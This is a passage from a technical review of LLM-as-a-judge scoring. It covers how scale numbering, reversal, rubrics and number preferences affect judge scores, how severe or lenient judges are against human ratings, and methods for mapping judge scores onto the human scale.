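Kim and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could measure how far the scores moved but not which range was best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared each item's average human and model scores using an intraclass correlation, which, like weighted kappa, falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread, not only in order. Agreement was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

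The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead is not very secure because each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The 0–100 scale did better on sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905), and the 0–10 scale did better on the chat answers of MT-Bench (0.570 against 0.517).

The human raters also changed scales, and they probably account for part of the weaker results on 0–10. Agreement among the six men was 0.904 on 0–5 but only 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932). Agreement with the models also fell further for the men than for the women. The study is therefore more useful for designing a new evaluation than for choosing a judge's scale when the human ratings already exist.

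In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) kept the human ratings fixed and renumbered the five levels of the judges' scale. The judges scored the coherence of human-rated news summaries from the SummEval dataset. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

| Numbers for the five levels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
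|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.245 | 0.452 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.370 | 0.468 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.355 | 0.313 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.349 | 0.336 |

The familiar 1–5 scale was best for both Qwen models but second worst for Llama, which did best on 3–7. Renumbering the scale can therefore change the ranking of the answers as well as the level of their scores. In the JudgeMoE experiments, the best range also varied by judge and dataset, so the studies don't support a single best scale.

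These two studies also don't show how many levels a scale should have. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every scale, so even the 0–5 scale had far more than six possible scores, and Fujinuma always used five levels.

### Reversing the scale

A prompt can also make 1 the best score and 5 the worst. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested seven judges this way on five benchmarks, leaving the criteria unchanged. A reversed score *s* converts back to 6 − *s*, so a judge that follows the score descriptions should give the same rating after conversion. A judge that outputs 4 whichever way the scale runs would drop from 4 to 2.

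Judges don't always repeat their own scores, even at temperature 0, so the researchers also ran the normal prompt twice as a baseline. On SummEval, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when the prompt was repeated and in 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of 17 points. GPT-5.4 dropped only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%, so it was less sensitive to reversal even though its agreement afterward was similar to Gemma's. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on this benchmark, 25 points. Across all judges and benchmarks, agreement was lower after reversal than on a repeat run in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30.

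Most judges were less sensitive to reversal when rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, which they can check against the text, than when rating its coherence or relevance. Reversal also sometimes changed how judges ranked the systems. On BiGGen Bench, five judges ranked the systems identically in both directions, but GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a correlation of only 0.29.

Much of the disagreement on individual answers between ordinary scoring ranges may be noise. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, GPT-5-mini changed 17 to 27% of its scores on five-level scales. One level on a 0–5 scale is worth 20 points out of 100, so repetition alone could move roughly 17 to 27% of scores by more than 10 points. Kim and colleagues found differences that large in 14.2% of cases on average when they compared 0–5 with their other 12 main ranges. This comparison is rough because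 the two studies used different prompts, but noise can't explain the 81.5% on the 6.2–7.2 range.

On the three benchmarks with pairwise labels, averaging a normal score with a converted reversed one was more accurate than using a single normal score in 17 of 21 comparisons. But averaging any two scores can reduce noise, so a fairer comparison is with the average of two scores from the same direction. In 20 such tests, the mixed average was never clearly better than both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed ones. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal scores by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed scores by only 0.2, so most of the gain did not depend on mixing directions.

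### The order and names of the levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed how the score levels were presented but not what they meant. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). Five judges scored 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, both benchmarks with human ratings. The table gives the BiGGen Bench results for two of the judges.

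| Presentation of the levels | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3 8B: scores changed | Qwen3 8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Digits, 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Digits, random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

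Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3 8B's scores, but their Spearman correlation with human ratings rose slightly. Most of the changes were by one level. That share includes any changes that rerunning the original prompt would have produced.

The researchers recommend unconventional formats, such as a descending list, letters or Roman numerals. The descending list has the strongest support in their results. Across five judges and two datasets, it raised the correlation with human ratings in eight of ten cases, though never by much more than 0.03. Letters raised it in five cases, and Roman numerals and random order in three each.

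### A reference answer with a score

Li, Dou and colleagues noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers. To test this systematically, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers for levels 1 to 4 of each BiGGen Bench and FLASK item, and gave the judge one of these, labelled with its score. The judges, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, tended to give scores close to that of the reference.

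A reference answer worth a 5, like the one in the mitochondria prompt, did not pull scores toward 5 in this way. It changed 35 to 46% of the scores on BiGGen Bench but produced the highest correlations with human ratings. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.605 with such a reference and a majority vote over three runs, compared with 0.567 for one run without a reference. The gain may come partly from the voting and partly from the reference, which shows the judge what a good answer contains.

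### Do models favour certain numbers?

Many of these effects may occur because models tend to give certain numbers whatever they are rating. Fujinuma found that, on the 2–6 scale, two Llama models gave mostly 4s and two Qwen models gave mostly 2s to the same summaries.

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces models' tendency to overuse certain scores to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Four small models rated translations from 0 to 9 before and after this training. Afterward, scores clustered around 8 for several language pairs whose human ratings had quite different distributions. For English to German, the kurtosis of Gemma 7B's scores, a measure of how sharply they peak, rose from 0.27 to 128, compared with 1.48 for the human ratings. There was no such peak for translations from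 Nepali or Sinhala.

This comparison can't separate a preference for the number 8 from other causes of the clustering. Raw models follow instructions poorly, so their more varied scores may be partly random, as the researchers acknowledge. Despite the clustering, the trained models' scores also correlated better with human ratings in 24 of 28 translation comparisons. The many 8s may also reflect an assessment that most of the translations are good.

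### Asking for random numbers

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured models' bias toward particular numbers separately from their judgement of texts. It asked five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for a random whole number within the range of the scale, with no text to rate, and averaged the token probabilities over ten wordings of the request. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, but Llama 3.1 8B favoured the highest number, Qwen 2.5 14B often favoured 1, and Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the scale.

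The correction reduces the probability of the favoured numbers. If *p*ₖ is the judge's probability for rating *k* and *r*ₖ is its probability of naming *k* as a random number, the corrected probability is proportional to

*p*ₖ / (*r*ₖ)^*λ*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the correction. At *λ* = 0 nothing changes. Suppose the judge gives Answer A from the previous section its probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for ratings 3, 4 and 5, and names these as random numbers with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. At full strength (*λ* = 1), the three quotients are 0.5, 1.25 and 4. Renormalising gives 0.09, 0.22 and 0.70, and the mean rises from 4.30 to 4.61. The model rarely names 5 at random, so its 40% for a 5 counts as stronger evidence.

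The method worked better when the task description came before the request for a random number. This order raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.344 to 0.380 for summary coherence and from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity. About four-fifths of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while Qwen and Mistral hardly changed. The mean squared error on summaries fell from 2.15 to 1.02, so the scores were also closer in value to the human scores.

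The method barely helped on HelpSteer2, where people rate the helpfulness of chat answers from 0 to 4. Four of the five judges gave mostly 3s, while the most common human rating was 4. The score a judge gives most often is evidently not always the number it picks most often at random. These models rarely picked 3 at random, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely.

Fujinuma's contrastive decoding uses the same formula but takes *r*ₖ from a smaller model of the same family that rates the same answer. It assumes that both models are biased toward the same numbers but only the larger one is a good judge. Averaged over the four numberings, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 8B. The method works only if the smaller model is a bad judge. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen replaced the 3-billion one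 as the smaller model, the correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282, presumably because the subtraction also removed correct judgments.

### Scoring with and without a rubric

Adding a rubric can move scores much further than renumbering the scale, as Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) found in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*. Four open models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, with and without reference documents. The same models then scored every recommendation on seven questions, such as whether the dose was right and whether the treatment suited the patient's other illnesses. They scored under two conditions, one with only general descriptions of the score bands and one with a rubric for the individual patient, which three diabetes specialists had checked.

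Without the patient's rubric, the average score on each of the seven questions was between 74 and 78 out of 100. With it, the averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the middle half of the scores covered a range 1.7 to 3.7 times as wide. The largest drop, 50 points, was on a question about Korean insurance rules, which a model is unlikely to know in detail. The score gap between recommendations written with and without documents also grew, from 10–17 points to 20–72. Telling the judge to be strict rather than lenient had a much smaller effect, lowering scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points without the rubric and by 4.2 to 8.2 with it.

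The scoring procedure may also have caused these differences, because it changed along with the rubric. Judges without the patient's rubric gave a single number from 0 to 100. Judges with it gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each required element, and a program converted the total to a percentage. This procedure can lower scores by itself, since a recommendation that partly addresses every element gets 50. The wider gap shows that the judges could distinguish the two kinds of recommendation more easily, but the study has no clinicians' ratings of the recommendations, so it can't show whether 27 is closer than 74 to the score a doctor would give.

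### What prompt design can't settle

Without human ratings, it's safest for an evaluator to use an ordinary range, define the top and bottom scores, supply a specific rubric, and keep the format the same for every system. Repeating and reversing the prompt shows how unstable a judge is. However, a judge that rates every answer one level too high under both the original and reversed prompts would pass the reversal test perfectly, and only a comparison with human ratings would reveal its leniency.

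Sato and colleagues suggest that when no human ratings are available, one can choose a judge by avoiding the models whose scores cluster most, because greater clustering went with lower correlations with people (*r* = −0.60). This might rule out a judge that gives everything an 8, but not one that scores at random, since random scores are widely spread. The untrained models in the same study clustered less than the trained ones but were usually worse judges.

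Choosing between formats is harder still, because the best numbering in Fujinuma's table depends on the judge, and an evaluator needs human ratings to find it. The corrections for number preferences also need human ratings. The random-number test doesn't, but Asato and colleagues used between 208 and 1,500 human-scored examples per task to choose *λ*. Even with those examples, the result depended on the range of *λ* they allowed. When they raised the upper limit from 1 to 10, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the tuning examples often did worse on new ones. With that many human ratings, an evaluator could fit a correction to the judge's scores directly, without first explaining why the judge favours certain numbers.

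## Severity, leniency and compression against human ratings

In two large audits from 2026, most judges rated work lower than people did, although early studies had seemed to confirm the common complaint that judges give nearly everything a high score. Judges can also use less of the scale than people do. This compression is harder to establish than severity or leniency, because errors in the human ratings can produce the same pattern.

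### The early evidence for leniency

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 rate more than 7,300 texts in English and eight other languages. Three native speakers had rated each text, mostly on scales from 0 to 2. GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even where the human raters disagreed or gave lower ratings. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed on 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those a 0 or a 1. But the human raters had given most of the texts high ratings too. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's high agreement with the human raters may therefore come partly from its tendency to give high scores.

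Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95, and few were below 60. The models therefore used little of the scale, but this doesn't show that they were lenient, because humans rated these summaries on a scale from 1 to 5.

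In another test, the same researchers found GPT-4 harsher than human experts. The experts mostly gave the summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency with the source article, while GPT-4 often gave low scores. GPT-4 rated four qualities in one reply, and its consistency scores followed its coherence scores very closely (*r* = 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts). Some of the harshness may therefore have carried over from one score to the next.

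*Judging the Judges* (2024) examined judges that label answers "correct" or "incorrect". It models leniency by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict on some share of answers and labels the rest "correct" at a fixed rate. A rate above 0.5 indicates leniency. The estimated rate was 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B, but 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Most of the judges tested, all of them now old models, were lenient by this measure.

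### Workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson compared model judges with people who had experience in the relevant occupation. These workers rated AI-written responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them. A 1 means the response needs complete rework, a 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 means it is of superior quality. The study used 4,501 ratings, one per response, to test 33 judge configurations, each combining a model with a prompt and settings.

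Twenty-nine judge configurations rated the responses lower than the workers did on average, and four rated them higher. The median bias was −1.18 points. With a pass mark of 7, the workers passed 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' pass rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

The table shows some of the configurations. Pair accuracy measures how often a judge ranks two responses to the same task in the same order as the workers did. For each pair that the workers rated differently, the judge scores 1 for the same order, ½ for a tie and 0 for the opposite order, so guessing gives an average of 0.5.

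| Judge | Mean bias | Pass rate | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% | 0.595 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on worker ratings, responses scored together | −0.65 | 51.0% | 0.658 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% | 0.507 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on worker ratings, responses scored singly | +1.21 | 89.8% | 0.596 |
| Word-frequency baseline | −0.05 | 43.5% | 0.643 |
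| Workers | 0 | 61.1% | – |

The count of 29 out of 33 overstates how widespread severity is, because more than half of the configurations are versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It is fairer to count each model once, when it scores one response at a time without extra training or examples. Four of the six models Lyu and Thompson tested this way were severe: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was close to the workers' average, and Llama 3.3 70B gave almost everything an 8.

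Only one worker rated each response, so the individual ratings are noisy, but random errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of responses. The biases were nearly the same on a second set of 4,646 ratings, with different tasks and workers. Haiku's bias was −1.41 on both sets, and GPT-5.4-mini's was −2.50 on the first and −2.49 on the second. Neither set can show whether the judges were too harsh or the workers too generous. The workers' most common score was 9 in the ratings that Lyu and Thompson used for training.

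The differences are large enough to change conclusions about whole occupations. Workers passed more than half of the sampled responses in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%.

### A correct average with the wrong pass rate

GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest bias of the 33 configurations, but its pass rate was 17.3 percentage points too high. Its scores had a standard deviation 0.83 times that of the workers' ratings, so more of them fell near the pass mark. Suppose workers rate five responses 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9, and a judge rates them 4, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Both sets average 7, but the workers pass three responses and the judge passes four. The judge raises the second response from 6 to 7, which takes it over the pass mark, and the two responses it rates lower than the workers did still pass.

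The word-frequency baseline in the table had the opposite problem. Its average was almost exactly right, but it passed too few responses. The baseline is a simple regression, trained on 36,649 worker ratings, that predicts the worker's rating from the words in the response. Its pair accuracy was within 0.015 of the best judge's and above the median configuration's 0.631. The comparison favours the baseline, since most of the judges had no training on worker ratings. The baseline may also have learned to recognise particular AI models' writing, because the same models wrote responses in the training and test sets. Even so, a judge that can barely beat word counts has probably not learned much about what makes a response acceptable to a manager.

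### Choosing a judge by order or by pass rate

Pair accuracy is a poor measure of bias. Opus 4.7 and the trained Qwen model that scored responses one at a time ordered pairs almost equally well, with accuracies of 0.595 and 0.596, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale.

Lyu and Thompson tested what happens when an evaluator picks a judge by one measure and uses that judge for another purpose. They randomly split the test tasks in half, chose the best configuration on one half, and measured its errors on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times with 32 of the configurations, leaving out one that scored only 22% of the responses.

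| Measure used to choose the judge | Error in pass rate (percentage points) | Size of mean bias | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pair accuracy | 10.5 | 0.66 | 0.657 |
| Smallest error in pass rate | 5.8 | 0.53 | 0.639 |
| Smallest mean bias | 17.3 | 0.12 | 0.546 |

Choosing the judge by pass rate nearly halved the error in the pass rate and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. The least accurate pass rates came from choosing by mean bias, which selected GPT-OSS-120B every time. These figures depend on which judges were available, but an evaluator who already has human ratings can make the same comparison without collecting more.

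### Student essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judges on student essays. The main set has 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Graders give 0 to 200 points for each of five skills, for a total of up to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times.

Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human graders. Llama 3.3 70B, the exception, scored the essays 30 points higher on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a span of 219 points. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama's was 0.50 and Sonnet's was 0.53, so the two look almost the same by correlation alone.

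The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual graders. A different group of graders could have made all the judges look harsher or more lenient, but would not have changed the 219-point span, because all the judges scored the same essays.

The English essays have a better human reference because two trained raters scored each one. The 1,400 essays come from four sets with different tasks and scales. All 11 judges that scored them were harsher than the trained raters on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, the gap ran from 12% of the score range for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two trained raters differed by no more than 1%.

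This is good evidence that the judges were severe, but only under one kind of prompt. A limit of 100 tokens left no room for an explanation before the score. Rewording the English rubric also considerably changed the ranking of judges by severity, while rewording the Portuguese one hardly changed it.

### Why repeated calls don't remove bias

Evaluators often run a judge several times and average the scores. To see what this can achieve, we can write the judge's score for one essay as a sum of four parts:

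score = *h* + *b* + *d* + *e*.

Here *h* is the human score and *b* is the judge's average bias. The term *d* is the judge's remaining disagreement with the human score for this essay, which stays the same each time the judge runs, and *e* is random variation between runs. Averaging *k* runs reduces only the last part, so the expected squared error is

*b*² + Var(*d*) + Var(*e*)/*k*.

In the Portuguese essays, the average judge's scores had a standard deviation of 43 points between runs (a variance of 1,877). Sonnet 4.6's typical error (root mean squared error) with three runs was 243 points. If its runs varied as much as the average judge's, its error would be about 246 points with one run and about 242 with an unlimited number. Most of the remaining error comes from its bias of −189, which is the same in every run.

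Repeating a judgment makes its score more reproducible, but the essay judges needed few repeats. Nine of the 12 reached a standard threshold for consistency (0.80) with one run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from Sunkavalli's temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 changed no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Despite their consistency, the judges were not as accurate as people. The best judge's error was smaller than the gap between two trained raters' scores on only one of the four English sets.

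In the workplace audit, combining five runs of Qwen3.5-9B also left a bias of about −1.5, compared with −1.6 for single runs. Combining different judges can cancel opposite biases, but most of the judges were too harsh, so the four combinations that Lyu and Thompson tested still had a median bias of −1.31.

### Regression to the mean

On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the human graders did, on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. This also looks like strong compression, but errors in the human scores can produce the same pattern even when the judge doesn't compress at all.

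Suppose two answers both deserve a 3, but a human rater gives the first a 2 and the second a 4. A judge that correctly gives both a 3 seems too lenient on the first and too harsh on the second. The same effect, called regression to the mean, appears whenever an evaluator groups essays by a human score. The lowest group contains some essays that are weak and some that the rater underrated, so its average quality is higher than its average score. The reverse is true of the highest group.

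Its size depends on the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. In the simplest model,

expected quality = mean + reliability × (human score − mean).

If human scores have a mean of 600 and a reliability of 0.7, essays that a person scored 300 have true scores averaging 390, and essays scored 900 have true scores averaging 810. A judge that gave every essay its true score would therefore appear 90 points too lenient on the first group and 90 points too harsh on the second.

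With a second human rater, researchers can remove this effect. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater. The second rater's errors are unrelated to the sorting, so they should average out within each group. In the example, the second rater's scores would average 390 and 810, the same as the perfect judge's. If a judge still scores the weak group higher than the second rater does and the strong group lower, regression to the mean can't be the reason.

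Sunkavalli then fitted a line to each judge's difference from the second rater as the first rater's scores rose. A downward slope indicates compression.

| English essay set | Median slope across judges | Range of the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −0.72 | 5 points | Compression for all 11 judges |
| Set 2 | – | – | No compression |
| Set 7 | −3.28 | 12 points | Compression for all 11 judges |
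| Set 8 | +2.04 | 25 points | The reverse of compression |

The judges exaggerated the difference between weak and strong work on Set 8, which consists of long narrative essays. Judges therefore compress their scores on some tasks but not all. The gap of +62 to −216 in the Portuguese essays probably overstates the compression, because each of those essays has only one human score.

Errors in human ratings also complicate comparisons of spread, because they make human scores more spread out than the quality of the work. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.7, a perfect judge's scores would have a standard deviation only √0.7 = 0.84 times that of the human scores. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio of 0.83 therefore doesn't prove that the model underrated good responses and overrated bad ones, although it did produce the wrong pass rate. The same doubt applies to *MAGIC* (2025), where Google's Gemma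 3 12B gave essays scores that clustered near the middle, while people used the full range.

### Clock drawings

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied compression in the scoring of a medical test. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score.

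GPT-5 had the smallest average error of the four models, and 92% of its scores were within one level of the human score. But of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that they had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. The other models made the same kind of errors, as did GPT-5 on a separate collection of 386 drawings from Thailand.

One revised prompt for GPT-5 added 30 drawings with their human scores, five for each level. A second removed all medical terms, in case these made the model less likely to give extreme scores.

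| Prompt | Mean absolute error | Exact match on drawings scored 0 | Exact match on drawings scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped, mainly at the top of the scale, but did not remove the pattern. Removing the medical terms made it worse.

Some errors toward the middle are inevitable, because a score for a drawing at the end of the scale can only be wrong in one direction. Without a second human rater, the researchers also could not test for regression to the mean. However, they had trained an image model on the human scores, and it is a useful comparison because it used the same scale and was subject to the same errors in those scores. It erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-5's compression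 is partly real but much smaller than the errors at the ends of the scale alone would imply, although the trained model had also seen thousands of examples of how these raters score.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores even though it can give them. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, and to only 22 of those scored 5. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 could not tell the two groups apart by the raters' standard. If so, stretching its scores toward the ends of the scale would not help, because the drawings it scored 5 were no more likely to have a human score of 5 than of 4.

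### Arabic answers

Most judges were lenient in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and graded 302 answers from three AI models. Each answer earned points for required content and lost points for errors. Scores are percentages of the maximum and can be negative if the penalties exceed the points earned. The native speakers' grades averaged 36.17%.

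| Judge | Average difference from the human score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +6.56 |

The grading method probably contributed to this leniency. The human grader listed penalties only for errors they had found in the answer, and the judge then decided whether each error was present. Disagreeing about an error could therefore only raise the score, because the judge could not add penalties for errors the grader had missed. Mistakes about required content could raise or lower the score.

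The human grades are also less certain than those for the English essays. Only one person graded each answer, and Abdoli and colleagues found that the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. They report no margins of error, so GPT-5.4's −1.12 may not differ from zero.

### What depends on the judge, the prompt and the task

Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest judge of the workplace responses but one of the most lenient judges of the Arabic answers. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on the workplace responses and slightly lenient on the Portuguese essays, but harsher than the trained raters on the English essays, by 19% of the score range. Claude Haiku 4.5 was harsh on all of those three tasks. Severity is therefore partly a trait of the model, but it varies too much to predict from one task to another.

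The prompt can change the direction of the bias even with the same model and task. Lyu and Thompson compared a prompt that presents one response at a time with one that presents all the responses to a task together and includes examples that workers had rated.

| Judge | Mean bias, one response at a time | Mean bias, all together with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.50 | −2.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.09 | −1.58 |
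| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | −1.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on worker ratings | +1.21 | −0.65 |

The first prompt also asked the judge to complete the workers' whole survey, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the responses together. For the trained Qwen model, the second prompt raised the rank correlation with individual ratings from 0.214 to 0.263 but lowered the correlation with the workers' average for each task from 0.215 to 0.096. Both changes also appeared in a second set of tasks, for which Lyu and Thompson had fixed their criteria in advance. A judge that sees five responses side by side may use the scale mainly to rank them, which would make its scores less informative about the quality of the group as a whole.

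The trained model's leniency with the first prompt may come from how it chose its scores. The worker ratings it learned from averaged 6.92, but half of them were 8s or 9s. At temperature 0 the model wrote only its most probable score, which was an 8 or 9 for 89.8% of the responses and never a 7. Even a model that had learned the workers' ratings perfectly could be lenient, because the most common rating was well above the average. Lyu and Thompson did not test this explanation separately, but it is a good reason to compare the mean of a lenient judge's score distribution with its written score before retraining it.

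Severity also depends on the rubric and the language. When the essay judges gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges rated the same content in different languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew among the highest and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. Changing the order or names of the rubric levels seems to affect severity less. Li and colleagues found that such changes left the overall distribution of scores largely intact for every judge except Qwen3 8B, even though many individual scores changed.

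The evidence doesn't establish that models have become harsher as they have improved. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models scored one another's answers, and models whose answers scored higher tended to give lower scores (*r* = −0.685), but the study has no human ratings. In the essay audit, some newer versions were harsher than their predecessors and others were more lenient. The early and recent studies also used different tasks, so they can't show a trend over time.

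Severity recurs in recent comparisons with human raters, across workplace responses and essays in two languages. On a hate-speech scale calibrated with human ratings, every model in *Rating the Raters* (2026) flagged content more readily than the median person, which is another form of strictness. Leniency still occurs, as in the Arabic study, and compression can disappear or reverse from one set of English essays to the next. The most consistent finding is that judges with similar correlations to human ratings can differ greatly in how high or low they score overall. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's bias on their own task, with the same prompt and settings, and check the pass rate separately if they plan to report it.

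## Mapping judge scores onto the human scale

An evaluator with an anchor set can correct a judge without changing its model or prompt, by applying a function *g* that turns each judge score *j* into an estimate *g*(*j*) of the human rating. The four most common choices are a constant offset, a straight line, isotonic regression and quantile matching. Quantile matching is designed to reproduce how often people use each rating, while the other three are designed to predict individual ratings, and these goals can conflict.

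### A constant offset

The simplest correction adds the same amount to every score:

*g*(*j*) = *j* + mean(*h*) − mean(*j*),

where both means come from the anchor set. In the worked table this amount is −0.90, so judge scores of 3, 4 and 5 become 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. No other constant gives a lower squared error.

An offset assumes that the judge is wrong by the same amount at every level. Answers that the judge scored 3 got an average of 1.8 from people, and answers it scored 5 got an average of 4.3. The corrected scores are therefore still 0.3 too high for the 3s and 0.2 too low for the 5s. If a judge is too lenient on weak answers and equally harsh on strong ones, the two errors can cancel, leaving an offset of zero.

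### A straight line

A line can also correct the spread of the scores:

*g*(*j*) = *a* + *bj*, with *b* = cov(*j*, *h*) / var(*j*) and *a* = mean(*h*) − *b* · mean(*j*).

This is ordinary least-squares regression. In the worked table, *b* is 0.61 / 0.49 = 1.24 and *a* is −1.90, so the scores become 1.83, 3.08 and 4.32. Because the slope *b* is above 1, the mapping spreads the judge's scores out, whereas a slope below 1 would compress them.

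A line is unreliable outside the range of the anchors. This judge never gave a 2, but if it gave a new answer a 2, the line would return 0.59, below the bottom of the scale. A line also can't fit a curved relationship, for example when a judge separates weak answers well but gives nearly all good ones the same score.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher judge score never predicts a lower human rating. Among all functions that never decrease, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(*hᵢ* − *g*(*jᵢ*))². The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it as follows:

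1. Average the human ratings at each judge score.
2. Move up the scale and compare each average with the one below it.
3. If the higher judge score has the lower average, merge the two groups and give both the average of all their ratings.
4. Compare the merged group with the group below it, merge again if necessary, and continue upward.

In the worked table the averages already rise, so the algorithm merges nothing and the scores become 1.8, 3.1 and 4.3. The next table shows a smaller invented anchor set of 12 answers, where the algorithm has to merge twice.

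| Judge score | Answers | Human average | After first merge | After second merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

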